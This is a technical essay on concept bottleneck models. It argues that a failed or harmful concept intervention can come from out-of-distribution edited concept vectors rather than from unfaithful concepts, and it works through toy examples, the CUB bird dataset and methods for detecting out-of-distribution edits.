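# Out-of-distribution concept vectors and the reading of failed concept interventions

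## What a concept correction tests, and why a failed one is ambiguous

A concept bottleneck model classifies its input in two steps. It first predicts a list of properties that people have names for, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts a label, such as the species, from that list alone. Because the properties have names, someone looking at the same photograph can correct a wrong one and rerun the second step. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and current form, though systems for recognising faces and animals already used the same two steps in 2009. Interest has grown fast. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 such works, two from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

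Researchers use these corrections to repair predictions, and also as evidence about the model. If a person fixes a wrong concept and the species prediction does not improve, researchers usually conclude that the concept does not match its name. But fixing the wing colour while the crown colour is still wrong can give the second step a combination that was absent from its training data, and its output is then poor evidence about what "wing colour" means inside the model. The distinction matters in practice because a mismatched concept calls for better concepts, while an unfamiliar combination calls for a better second step or just more corrections.

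### The model and the edit

Suppose a toy task has three species and two yes/no concepts, "red wing" and "red crown". A male cardinal has both, a male scarlet tanager has only the red crown (its wings are black), and a crow has neither. With the concepts in that order, the true vectors are (1, 1) for the cardinal, (0, 1) for the tanager and (0, 0) for the crow. No bird in the task has (1, 0).

The first part of the model, the concept encoder *g*, turns a photograph *x* into a concept vector *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), usually with one number between 0 and 1 for each concept. The second part, the label predictor *f*, turns that vector into a predicted label *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). In a strict bottleneck, *ĉ* is the only input to *f*. For a photograph of a cardinal in deep shade, *g* might return (0.1, 0.2), and *f* would output "crow".

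A concept intervention overwrites one or more of the predicted values at test time, normally with the annotated true values *c*. If *S* is the set of corrected concepts, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, write the edited vector as

$$\hat c_i^{(S)} = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ \hat c_i & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

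The corrected entries hold true values, and the others keep the encoder's predictions. Correcting only the wing of the shaded cardinal is a partial intervention and gives (1, 0.2), while correcting both concepts is a full intervention and gives (1, 1). Verghese and colleagues point out that partial interventions are the realistic case, since a model can have hundreds of concepts and users will not check them all.

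Many label predictors take unbounded raw scores (logits) as input, so a correction has no "true" score to copy in. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of a concept's score over the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Concept embedding models, proposed by Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), hold two vectors for each concept, one for its presence and one for its absence. The encoder passes on a blend of the two, weighted by the concept's predicted probability, and a correction replaces the blend with the vector for the true state.

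An intervention changes a value inside the model, not the world. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with knee arthritis. Swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, in which case inducing swelling in a patient would not change the arthritis grade. Giving the model the true swelling value can still improve its predicted grade, because swelling is good evidence of the grade. The fact that a concept does not cause the label therefore cannot explain a failed correction, since the effect of a correction depends on whether *f* learned to use the concept as evidence.

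### What the label predictor receives in training

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts. The input that *f* receives during training is the difference that matters most for interpreting a failed correction.

In independent training, *f* learns to map the true concepts to the label, *g* separately learns to predict the concepts, and the two meet only at test time. In sequential training, *g* comes first and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

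$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

where *L_Y* is the loss on the label, *L_C* the loss on each concept, and *λ* sets how much the concepts count. Here too *f* works from predicted concepts, and the label loss can also reshape those predictions. A small *λ* leaves the concept values free to drift away from their names towards whatever helps the label.

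The inputs to an independently trained *f* are therefore like its training data after a full correction and less like it before any correction. For sequential and joint training the reverse is true, because true concepts generally have a different distribution from predicted ones. A partial correction produces a vector with some true and some predicted entries, and none of the three schemes trains *f* on such mixtures. This is often harmless, since the mixture is almost the true vector when the remaining predictions are confident and right. Problems arise when some of them are wrong, which is also when people want to make corrections.

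### The bird dataset

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, a single crowdworker, not a bird expert, marked 312 yes/no attributes. These labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the majority value of each attribute for that species. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species. This left 112 binary concepts, which most later work uses. Concepts whose names begin the same way form a group, such as all the wing colours. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) count 28 groups in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*.

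The majority vote gives all photographs of a species the same true concept vector, so the data contain at most 200 distinct true vectors. The 112 entries could form 2¹¹² vectors, or about 5 × 10³³.

It also makes "the true value" ambiguous. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species-level values with the crowdworkers' original marks and found that they agree on about 82% of photograph–concept pairs. Keeping only the marks the workers were certain about raises this to just 84%. A correction on CUB often supplies the value typical of the species, which may not be visible in the photograph.

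Whether the concepts are enough to identify the species depends on the same choice. A concept set is incomplete when the annotated concepts do not determine the label, or formally when *H*(*Y* | *C*) > 0, meaning that some uncertainty *H* about the label *Y* remains once all the concepts *C* are known. With species-level values, each species has its own vector and no uncertainty remains, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treat the 112 concepts as a complete description of the task. Saralajew and colleagues, who call CUB incomplete, trained classifiers on the per-photograph marks instead, and the best one named the right species 37.5% of the time. Annotation errors account for some of that shortfall, so it does not measure only what the concepts leave out. The two descriptions do not really conflict, since they refer to different annotations.

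Some designs compensate for an incomplete concept set with a residual, an unlabelled part of the representation that the label predictor receives along with the named concepts. Intervening on a concept normally leaves the residual unchanged.

### Faithful concepts and the correction test

A concept is faithful when its value represents what its name describes and the label predictor uses it with that meaning. Not all authors require both conditions. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines faithfulness for the encoder only, as the lowest expected error in recovering the intended concepts on the task's own data, and argues that good label accuracy does not establish faithfulness.

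On CUB, a model can have high concept accuracy without reading each concept from the matching part of the bird. A model that recognises the species could look up that species' concept vector and score 100% without using the wing. Saralajew and colleagues found a milder version of this in a model that takes each concept score from one small patch of the image. They trained it on the species-level values and checked where the decisive patch lay. The patch was near the right part 80% of the time for head concepts and 18% of the time for body concepts. Most of the wing, body and tail scores came from the head, which is a good guide to the species.

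Saralajew and colleagues also explain how such a concept would spoil a correction. If the "curved beak" score really tracks the species, the label predictor *f* learns to treat it as evidence of the species. Someone who inspects the beak and fixes the score then supplies a number with a different meaning from the one *f* learned. They ran no interventions, so this is an argument about what should happen, but it is a good argument and the best reason to take the usual reading of failed corrections seriously.

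Accuracy on the concepts doesn't show how *f* uses them, so corrections have become a standard test. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes the response to corrections as an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly. The test distinguishes a model that reasons from its concepts from one that displays them next to an answer obtained some other way. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the test under the heading "Faithfulness via Human Intervention", using a text classifier that predicts the label from a written caption, which serves as the bottleneck. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on images from the 20 most often misclassified classes of each dataset; on a set of flower photographs, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8%. But the added concept was the top-ranked one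 for the correct class, so the edit also gave the classifier a strong hint about the answer. The gain shows that the classifier responds to the added words, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier takes them in their ordinary sense.

One way for a concept to fall short of its name is leakage: its representation carries information about the label or about other concepts beyond the true value of that concept. In the toy task, a cardinal's "red crown" might come out at 0.97 and a tanager's at 0.91. Both mean "yes", yet *f* can tell the species apart by the decimals. Espinosa Zarlenga states this with mutual information *I*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If *Ĉᵢ* is the representation of concept *i* and *Cᵢ* its true value, there is leakage about the label when

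$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

and leakage about another concept *j* when *I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Cⱼ*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Cⱼ*). Leakage leaves the numerical effect of an edit perfectly real. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the case of a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes gender: one can predict exactly what editing the unit will do to the output, and the label "sports" is still an incomplete description of it.

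### The inference and the premise it needs

The reasoning from a failed correction usually runs like this:

1. A person replaced a wrong concept value with the true one.
2. The label did not improve.
3. So the concept is unfaithful.

The step to (3) also assumes that a faithful concept would have improved the label once it had its true value. This is reasonable only where *f* has learned to handle the vector it receives. Madsen and colleagues include that condition in their definition of a faithful explanation. The explanation must predict what an intervention will do (agreement), and the intervention must stay within the kinds of states that occurred in the model's training or that the model was explicitly trained to handle (validity). Their main example is removing a word from a language model's input. If the model was never trained with a gap in that position, its output reflects extrapolation,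 and the measured effect of the word is unreliable.

They ask that edited concept values stay within the observed ranges or among sampled concept values. This condition is too weak when applied to one entry at a time. In the vector (1, 0.2), a wing value of 1 is normal for cardinals and a crown value of 0.2 is normal for crows, but no bird in the task has both.

If a concept is faithful and the corrected vector is in distribution, we should expect the correction to bring an improvement. If it doesn't, at least one of those conditions is false, but we can't tell which from that result alone. Verghese and colleagues offer a possible explanation for harmful corrections: correcting one concept without the concepts that depend on it could push the vector out of distribution, even when the concept set is complete.

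Espinosa Zarlenga reaches a similar conclusion from the debate about leakage. Replying to the many authors who hold that leakage makes corrections unreliable, he argues that a model's response to corrections also depends on the label predictor, so the concept representations alone cannot determine it. For example, hybrid models, which keep the named concepts and the residual in separate entries, can have well-separated concepts and still respond badly to corrections if they are trained only on the ordinary joint loss. Under the three-line inference, a failed correction counts against the concept by default, even though the fault may lie in *f*.

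"Did not improve" also covers two different results. Suppose *f* is a single linear layer, as in the bird models of Koh and colleagues, with a weight *w* for each pair of species and concept. Correcting concept *i* changes the lead of the right species *y* over a rival *y′* by

$$(w_{y,i} - w_{y',i})\,(c_i - \hat c_i)$$

If the two weights are about equal, the edit has almost no effect on the prediction. The top label can also stay the same because the change was too small to reverse the ranking, so it helps to record the loss as well as the label. If the weight difference has the wrong sign, the correct edit makes the prediction worse.

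An edit with no effect suggests that the label depends on something other than the concept. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) predicts that a model that bypasses its concepts will respond less to both right and wrong edits. Saralajew and colleagues found some direct evidence of bypassing in concept embedding models. When they blurred the body part that a concept describes, the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, while the concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1.

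A harmful edit is different, because it shows that *f* does respond to the concept. Whatever is wrong, *f* is not ignoring the entry. Verghese and colleagues measure harm as the change in average loss *L*,

$$\eta(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(y, f(\hat c^{(S)}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(y, f(\hat c))\big]$$

with any residual held fixed, and call a correction harmful when *η*(*S*) is above zero and safe otherwise. "Safe" in this sense includes corrections that do nothing at all, which a test of faithfulness would count as failures. And since *η* is an average, a safe correction can still hurt individual birds.

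Besides an unfaithful concept, the following can keep a correct edit from helping. More than one may affect the same edit, and finding one does not show that the concept is faithful.

- The edited vector may be out of distribution, meaning absent from the vectors on which *f* trained or very improbable among them, so that the output is an extrapolation.
- The old value may have carried leaked information that *f* relied on, and the true value erases it.
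- The concept set may be incomplete, in which case even a fully correct vector leaves the label open.
- A residual may still favour the old label after the edit.
- If *f* trained on predicted concepts, it may have adapted to the encoder's habitual errors and handle true values badly.
- The supposedly true value may itself be wrong, as when experimenters set every concept that is not visible in the photograph to zero, a practice that Shin and colleagues found to raise the error even where the encoder had predicted every concept correctly.

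## How a correct edit creates a combination the label predictor never saw

A correct edit can push the predicted label further from the truth just because the resulting concept vector was absent from the training data. This can happen even when the annotated concepts determine the species, no concept leaks, there is no residual, and the label predictor fits its training data perfectly. Whether it happens depends on features of the label predictor that the training data doesn't constrain.

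### Three predictors that agree on every training vector

Suppose every bird's wings have exactly one of three colours: red, black or brown. Each colour has its own yes/no concept (a one-hot coding), so a red wing is (1, 0, 0), a black one (0, 1, 0) and a brown one (0, 0, 1). A linear label predictor compares species A with species B by the score

$$s = d_0 + d_1\cdot\text{red} + d_2\cdot\text{black} + d_3\cdot\text{brown}$$

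and outputs A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. In training on true concepts, the predictor meets only three different vectors. Say that the training data call for scores of 2 on red wings, −2 on black and −1 on brown. Each of the following predictors, P, Q and R, gives exactly those scores.

| Predictor | *d₀* | Weights (red, black, brown) | Red wing | Black wing | Brown wing | Red and black both on |
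|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | (2, −2, −1) | 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Q | −3 | (5, 1, 2) | 2 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| R | 3 | (−1, −5, −4) | 2 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Now the encoder receives an image of a red-winged bird of species A and wrongly outputs "black". All three predictors score the bird at −2 and output B. A person sees the red wing and sets "red wing" to 1, but "black wing" stays at 1, so the vector becomes (1, 1, 0). P now scores the bird at 0, a tie. Q scores it at 3, a stronger score for A than a real red wing gets. R scores it at −3, so the correct edit has increased its confidence in the wrong answer.

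The red-wing concept is as faithful in R as in P or Q. Its value means what its name describes, and R gives every red-winged training bird the same score as P and Q do. Someone who ran the correction test on R would still record a harmful intervention and, under the usual interpretation, would attribute the harm to the concept.

Replacing the whole colour, by setting red to 1 and black to 0, gives a score of 2 in all three. Koh and colleagues did this in their bird experiments by assuming that a person gives the wing colour in a single answer.

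The order of the edits matters too. If the person first sets "black wing" to 0, the vector becomes (0, 0, 0) and the scores are 0 for P, −3 for Q and 3 for R. This time the edit harms Q and helps R, so we can't call either of them the good predictor based on one correction.

### What training leaves open

In every training vector exactly one colour is on, so red + black + brown = 1. If we add a number *t* to all three weights and subtract *t* from the intercept *d₀*, no training score changes. Starting from P, *t* = 3 gives Q and *t* = −3 gives R. On any other vector, the score differs from P's by

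$$t\,(\text{red} + \text{black} + \text{brown} - 1)$$

With two colours on, the difference is *t* itself. Since *t* can be any number, so can the score after the edit.

The training scores determine the differences between weights. The red weight exceeds the black weight by 4 in all three predictors, so swapping black for red always raises the score from −2 to 2. But switching red on by itself adds only the red weight, which is 2, 5 or −1 depending on the predictor. The training data do not determine the sign of this weight, which decides whether the edit helps or harms.

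The scores differ most when the edit corrects a confident mistake. If the encoder had been less confident and output 0.45 for red and 0.55 for black, setting red to 1 would bring the total to 1.55 instead of 2. The scores would then be 0.9 for P, 2.55 for Q and −0.75 for R, and the gap between Q and R would be 3.3 instead of 6.

One thing that decides *t* is the starting weights. In plain gradient descent, each training bird changes its own colour's weight and the intercept by the same amount, so *d₁* + *d₂* + *d₃* − *d₀* keeps its initial value. If the weights and intercept all start at zero and training minimises squared error, the predictor ends at *t* = 0.25, and the edited vector (1, 1, 0) scores 0.25. Training would have to start with that quantity at 11 to end at Q, and at −13 to end at R. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) gives the general result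 that when many linear solutions fit the data exactly, gradient descent in the limit of small steps ends at the one closest to where it started. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) adds that a suitable start leads to any chosen solution.

Regularisation, a penalty that favours small weights, also changes *t*. Among the predictors that fit the three training scores, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights (excluding the intercept) gives (1, 1, 0) a score of 0.33. If we minimise the sum of absolute weights instead, the score is 1.

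The optimiser and the architecture have a similar influence. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that changing the training algorithm, or even its settings, can lead to a different solution. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example in which a model stores each weight as the square of another number. If those numbers start small, gradient descent tends towards the smallest sum of weights instead of the smallest sum of squared weights.

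The edit can do harm even when training starts from small weights, as it usually does. On this toy task, such training would end near P, so Q and R may look contrived. But suppose brown wings were much stronger evidence for A, so that the training scores were 1 for red, −2 for black and 10 for brown. Gradient descent from zero then gives an intercept of 2.25 and weights of (−1.25, −4.25, 7.75). Switching red on while black stays on lowers the score from −2 to −3.25. The red weight is negative because red favours A far less than brown does, and the intercept has absorbed part of brown's support.

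The real bird data constrain a linear predictor more tightly than three vectors do. Each species has 112 weights and an intercept, and there are up to 200 distinct true vectors on which to fit them, which could be enough to remove the exact freedom that *t* represents. But a species classifier only has to rank the right species first, not produce exact scores, and many sets of weights can do that. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* cites the known result that when logistic regression is trained by gradient descent on classes that a linear boundary can separate, the weights keep growing and their direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin. The training method therefore again determines which boundary is learned among those that classify the training data equally well.

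### Label predictors that are not linear

In the wing example, two linear predictors that fit the training scores can differ only in *t*. A non-linear predictor can also contain a term such as *e* × red × black, where *e* is any number. This term is zero for every bird with a single wing colour, so training on true concepts gives no information about *e*. An edit that leaves both colours on adds *e* to the score. Removing the intercept would force a linear predictor to be P, but it would not constrain *e* in a non-linear one.

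Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study this situation for functions of yes/no inputs. They assume that training covers one part of the input space completely, with zero error, and omits the rest. Of the omitted part they write that "all bets are off" unless something in the training method favours the right answer. One of their examples has almost the same form as the wing colours. A network learns the majority vote of three voters, each coded as 1 or −1, from data in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1. Any function of the form

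$$\text{majority}(x) + \Delta(x)\,(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$$

fits these data perfectly, whatever Δ is, because the product is zero whenever at least one of the first two voters chose 1.

Training does not pick Δ at random. For three kinds of model that are simple enough to analyse, Abbe and colleagues prove that it settles on the fitting function of lowest degree, meaning roughly the one that multiplies as few inputs together as possible. Encoder-only Transformers showed the same tendency in experiments. For the three voters that function is

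$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3)$$

The simplest function that fits the training data is right on every vote in that data, but it is not the majority function. If voters 1 and 2 both choose −1 and voter 3 chooses 1, the majority is −1 and the function outputs 1. The network's answer on the unseen votes is therefore predictable and wrong.

For wing colours, a preference for low-degree terms is fairly harmless. The network can fit the data without the red × black term, so the preference removes that term and leads back to the linear solution that scores 0.33 on (1, 1, 0). But the preference may not hold in every model. Abbe and colleagues report that very large learning rates and some other architectures put more weight on the high-degree terms.

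Corrections sometimes work better with a more flexible label predictor. Koh and colleagues also tested their models on knee x-rays, where the label predictor grades arthritis from ten clinical measurements. When they replaced its three-layer network with a linear layer, corrections became less effective, although accuracy before any correction was similar. They call this surprising and don't explain it. One possible explanation is that the x-ray annotations vary even among patients with the same grade, so a network can learn from many combinations how the measurements interact. The bird data contain only one combination per species.

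### Impossible, unseen and rare combinations

The vector (1, 1, 0) is impossible under the rule that a wing has one colour. No photograph could have it as its true vector, so it has no correct species, and collecting more photographs would not help. The rule comes from how the task is coded. If annotators could mark both colours on a red and black wing, the same vector would describe an ordinary bird.

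Edits can also break an implication between concepts. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) point out in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* that if a user switches off "Animal" in a standard model, "Dog" stays on. Their own model also switches off the more specific concepts.

Other combinations are possible but absent from the training data. In the cardinal, tanager and crow task, no bird has a red wing without a red crown, yet such a bird could exist. A label predictor could respond sensibly to it by treating the wing and the crown as separate pieces of evidence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) explains why training may not produce such a predictor. Some models that fit the training data combine the parts correctly and others do not, so something beyond the data has to favour the correct ones. The probability of reaching a correct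 solution drops sharply as the number of unseen combinations grows.

Impossible combinations and possible but unseen ones both appear zero times in the training data, so telling them apart requires knowing what the concepts mean. The difference matters for repair because new examples can teach the predictor about a possible bird, although in the bird data those examples would have to show new species. The only sensible ways to handle an impossible vector are to avoid it or to train the predictor to tolerate it.

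Some edited combinations do occur in training, but rarely. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) describes a yellow warbler whose "yellow primary colour" the encoder has missed. When a user corrects it, a standard model leaves "yellow crown" as unlikely as before, although yellow warblers are yellow all over. Plenty of birds have a yellow body and a crown of some other colour, so the edited vector is possible, but it is uncommon among mostly yellow birds.

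### Correlation without exclusivity

Rare combinations cause the same problem as impossible ones, in a weaker form. Code "yellow body" and "yellow crown" as ½ for yes and −½ for no. Suppose that yes and no are equally common for both, and that the two concepts agree in 95% of training birds, which makes their correlation 0.9. A linear score *d₀* + *d₁*·body + *d₂*·crown then depends on the weights in two ways:

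$$\text{both yellow: } d_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2) \qquad\qquad \text{yellow body only: } d_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 - d_2)$$

Birds whose body and crown agree provide information about the sum of the weights, and only the remaining 5% provide information about the difference. The score depends on that difference after someone corrects the body but leaves the crown wrong.

Gradient descent on squared error learns the sum (1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*) times as fast as the difference, where *ρ* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, this ratio is 19. When the error in the sum has fallen to a millionth of its initial size, the error in the difference is still about half its initial size. If training stops there, the response to the edited vector still depends heavily on the starting weights. Longer training would remove this dependence, because the data contain exceptions. As the correlation rises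 to 1, the exceptions go from rare to absent, the ratio becomes infinite, and no amount of training helps.

The same problem has a longer history in research on feature importance. A common way to measure how much a model relies on one input is to shuffle that input's values across the dataset and see how much the predictions worsen. If the input is correlated with another, shuffling creates combinations far from the data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains that random forests and neural networks have to extrapolate to these combinations, so the method overstates the importance of correlated inputs. Plots of how the output changes with a single input can be reasonable where there are data but very different elsewhere. Unlike shuffling, a concept correction sets the input to its true value, but it also leaves the correlated inputs unchanged. *Trustworthy Feature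 Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes ways to restrict the shuffling so that the new points stay close to the data distribution, and reports a dramatic improvement in finding the variables that matter.

A rare combination may also be the normal description of another species. The shaded cardinal has predicted values of 0.1 for "red wing" and 0.2 for "red crown". If a person corrects the crown first, the vector becomes (0.1, 1), which nearly matches the tanager's. The label predictor would then be right to output "tanager" for that vector, but the bird's label would stay wrong until the person also corrected the wing. This failure can occur even when the concepts are faithful and the label predictor isn't extrapolating.

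### Why half a correction can be less plausible than none

Replacing a false value with a true one can make the whole vector less plausible when the wrong values fit together. The vector (0, 1, 0) is wrong for the red-winged bird but normal for a black-winged one, and the fully corrected vector (1, 0, 0) is also normal. Correcting only the first value gives (1, 1, 0), which has both colours on and describes no bird. In the yellow-bird example, 47.5% of training birds are yellow on both parts and 47.5% on neither, while only 2.5% have a yellow body with a different crown. Correcting the body alone moves the vector from a common combination to one that is 19 times rarer, and then correcting the crown moves it back to a common one.

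The number of such intermediate vectors grows quickly with the number of concepts that differ. If the encoder outputs the vector of the wrong species, and it differs from the right one in ten concepts, correcting some but not all of them can produce 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 vectors. At most 198 of these can match the other 198 species in the dataset, so at least 824 match no species.

If the encoder gets only one concept wrong, however, correcting that concept replaces an unfamiliar vector with a familiar one. How often corrections produce unfamiliar vectors therefore depends on whether an encoder's errors occur alone or in consistent groups.

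There is good reason to expect concept errors to occur in groups. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) considers a dataset of fruit in which all the red fruits are cherries, so "red fruit" and "circular fruit" always occur together. An encoder can then score well on both concepts by using only the colour, but when it gets the colour wrong, it will get the shape wrong too. The paper proves that such low-error encoders exist whenever concepts are correlated strongly enough.

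The bird encoders can also make joint errors when they score the wings and tail from the head, because a misleading head can then produce wrong values for several parts at once. Saralajew and colleagues note that standard models also predict all the concepts from one shared list of image features, which can make several concepts switch on together when only some are present. In one such model, the overall magnitude of those features had a correlation of 0.575 with the number of concepts whose scores were near the maximum. These findings make it likely that a bird's wrong concepts will match another species, though they don't directly measure how often this happens.

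Encoders also make enough errors that an edit usually corrects only some of them. The independently trained encoders of Koh and colleagues got 3.4% of the bird concepts wrong, or about four of the 112 per photograph on average. If the errors cluster, many photographs have none and the rest average considerably more than four.

When one concept is corrected, standard models leave their predictions for the others unchanged, even if they no longer fit the correction. For example, verifying "white wing" makes "white belly" more likely, but the model's belly prediction stays the same. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the weak effect of corrections to this independent treatment of concepts. The model in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead predicts all the other concepts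 again from the image and the corrected value.

Verghese and colleagues were referring to such half-corrected vectors when they wrote, in October 2026, that out-of-distribution states "can occur even in completeness". They did not test this separately. Their experiments used incomplete concept sets and models with a residual. A correction can also conflict with the residual, so the harm they measured may not come from the named concepts alone. The wing-colour example rules out this other cause, because the colours determine the species and there is no residual. Verghese and colleagues also warn that a series of corrections can pass through implausible vectors and do harm on the way, even if the full correction is harmless. For example, predictor R's score falls from −2 to −3 when the person switches red on, then rises to 2 when they switch black off.

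## Checking whether an edited concept vector is out of distribution

To check whether a corrected vector is out of distribution, we need a reference set that represents the concept vectors the label predictor was trained on, and a score for how far the corrected vector is from that set. The choice of reference set matters at least as much as the choice of score. Some scores take a few lines of code, while others need a model of how all the concepts vary together.

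### The reference set

The reference set should contain the concept vectors that the label predictor *f* received in training. These are the true concept vectors if *f* was trained independently, and the encoder's predictions if it was trained sequentially. In joint training, the predictions change as the encoder learns, so it is sensible to use those of the final encoder.

The same edited vector can be in distribution for one predictor and out of distribution for another. Suppose the encoder often misses the crown colour of cardinals in shade and returns vectors such as (0.95, 0.2). A sequentially trained predictor has then been trained on many cardinals with vectors close to the half-corrected vector (1, 0.2), and has learned to label them correctly. An independently trained predictor has had no similar vectors in its training data.

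How an edit sets a concept's value also matters. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares several kinds of edit and reports that one, which discards the size of the concept activations, "introduces a substantial distribution shift". Mild increases that left the rest of the representation unchanged had a better balance between predictions they corrected and predictions they made wrong.

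If *f* receives more than the named concept values, the check has to cover those other inputs too. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, added noise to bird photographs and then corrected the concepts. In a plain bottleneck, correcting a concept replaces its value with a constant that doesn't depend on the photograph, so the vector gets closer to the training distribution as a person corrects more concepts. In concept embedding models, the representations of noisy photographs stayed visibly separate from those of clean ones even after every concept was corrected, and a check on the concept values alone would miss this difference.

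### The 200 vectors of the bird data

The majority vote within each species leaves an independently trained predictor very little variety to learn from. The vote removes differences in wording, as when one crowdworker marks a belly as red and another as rufous, but Koh and colleagues acknowledge that it also removes real differences, such as those between males and females or between young and adult birds.

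The predictor is probably trained on exactly 200 of the 2¹¹² possible vectors, one for each species. Shin and colleagues found that correcting every concept reduces the species error to 0%, which could not happen if two species shared a vector. The official training set has 5,994 photographs, so each vector appears about 30 times.

Exact matching against these 200 vectors flags almost every partial edit. Even if we first round the predicted values to 0 or 1, a partly corrected vector matches only if all the remaining concepts are right or if it happens to match another species. Many uncorrected vectors fail too. If the encoder's 3.4% error rate were independent across concepts, only about 2% of photographs would have all 112 concepts right. Clustered errors would raise that share by an unknown amount.

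Most of these flags are also uninformative. Shin and colleagues report that a single wrong concept raises the species error by 25%, so *f* still labels most vectors with one wrong concept correctly, even though almost none of them can be among the 200.

Majority voting can also put an accurate concept vector out of distribution. Most photographs of black terns in the dataset show black underparts, but some show white ones, and the vote labels them all black. Shin and colleagues found that models predict "black underparts" for the white-bellied terns and so get the species right, whereas entering the values visible in the photograph can lead to the wrong species. A correction helps classify these birds correctly only if it sets the value to black. Someone who enters the white they see creates a vector that describes the bird accurately but is absent from the training set. A check would be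 right to flag it, because it tests whether *f* was trained on such vectors, not whether the annotation is accurate.

### Rules and pairs

The simplest check is whether the edited vector breaks a rule of the annotation scheme, and it requires only the scheme itself. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studies breast-ultrasound images that experts described in six fields. Five fields allow only one choice, so a vector that gives a lesion two shapes breaks a rule. The sixth field, the margin of the lesion, allows several choices. This check finds impossible vectors but misses possible combinations that were absent from training, such as a bird with a red wing but no red crown.

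Running the rules on the training vectors first is worthwhile because annotators break them. In a dataset of celebrity faces, for instance, some people are labelled as having both blond and black hair. Majority voting can also break rules. If no wing colour gets more than half the votes for a species, its vector has no wing colour.

Counting pairs of values finds some of what the rules miss. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, work with the probability that one concept is present given that another is:

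$$M_{ij} = P(c_j = 1 \mid c_i = 1)$$

The concept co-occurrence matrix, estimated from the training labels and used to fill in uncorrected concepts, can also help check whether an edited vector is out of distribution. An entry of 0 means that the two concepts never occur together, and an entry of 1 means that concept *i* never occurs without concept *j*. In the toy task, "red wing" never occurs without "red crown", so the check flags (1, 0.2) once we round it to (1, 0). Pairs in which both concepts are absent need a separate count. The 112 bird concepts form only 6,216 pairs, so the check takes very little computation.

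With 200 vectors, many pairs will be missing by chance. If two unrelated concepts each occur in ten species, the fewest that Koh and colleagues allowed, there is a 59% chance that no species has both. The flag still correctly shows that *f* was never trained on the pair, but it doesn't show that the pair is impossible.

The pair check cannot detect new combinations of three or more values. If the training vectors are (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), every pair of values occurs in one of them, so (1, 1, 1) passes even though *f* was never trained on it.

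### Distance to the nearest training vector

A distance takes all the concepts into account at once. For each training vector *v* we add up the absolute differences from the edited vector, and we keep the smallest total:

$$d(\hat c) = \min_{v} \sum_i |\hat c_i - v_i|$$

The table gives this distance for the shaded cardinal, with the three true vectors as the reference set.

| Correction | Vector (wing, crown) | Nearest training vector | Distance |
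|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.1, 0.2) | Crow (0, 0) | 0.3 |
| Wing only | (1, 0.2) | Cardinal (1, 1) | 0.8 |
| Crown only | (0.1, 1) | Tanager (0, 1) | 0.1 |
| Both | (1, 1) | Cardinal (1, 1) | 0 |

Unlike exact matching, the distance distinguishes a vector that nearly matches a training vector from one that resembles nothing in training. But it weights every concept equally. Adding a second wing colour, which no bird has, increases the distance by 1, and so does changing a concept that varies freely between similar species.

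### A model of the joint distribution

The checks that require the most computation estimate how probable the whole vector is. A common score is −log *p*(*c*), which is high for improbable combinations. Energy-based models learn an energy *E*(*c*), with *p*(*c*) proportional to *e*^(−*E*(*c*)). This energy ranks vectors in the same order as −log *p*(*c*) without requiring the exact probabilities.

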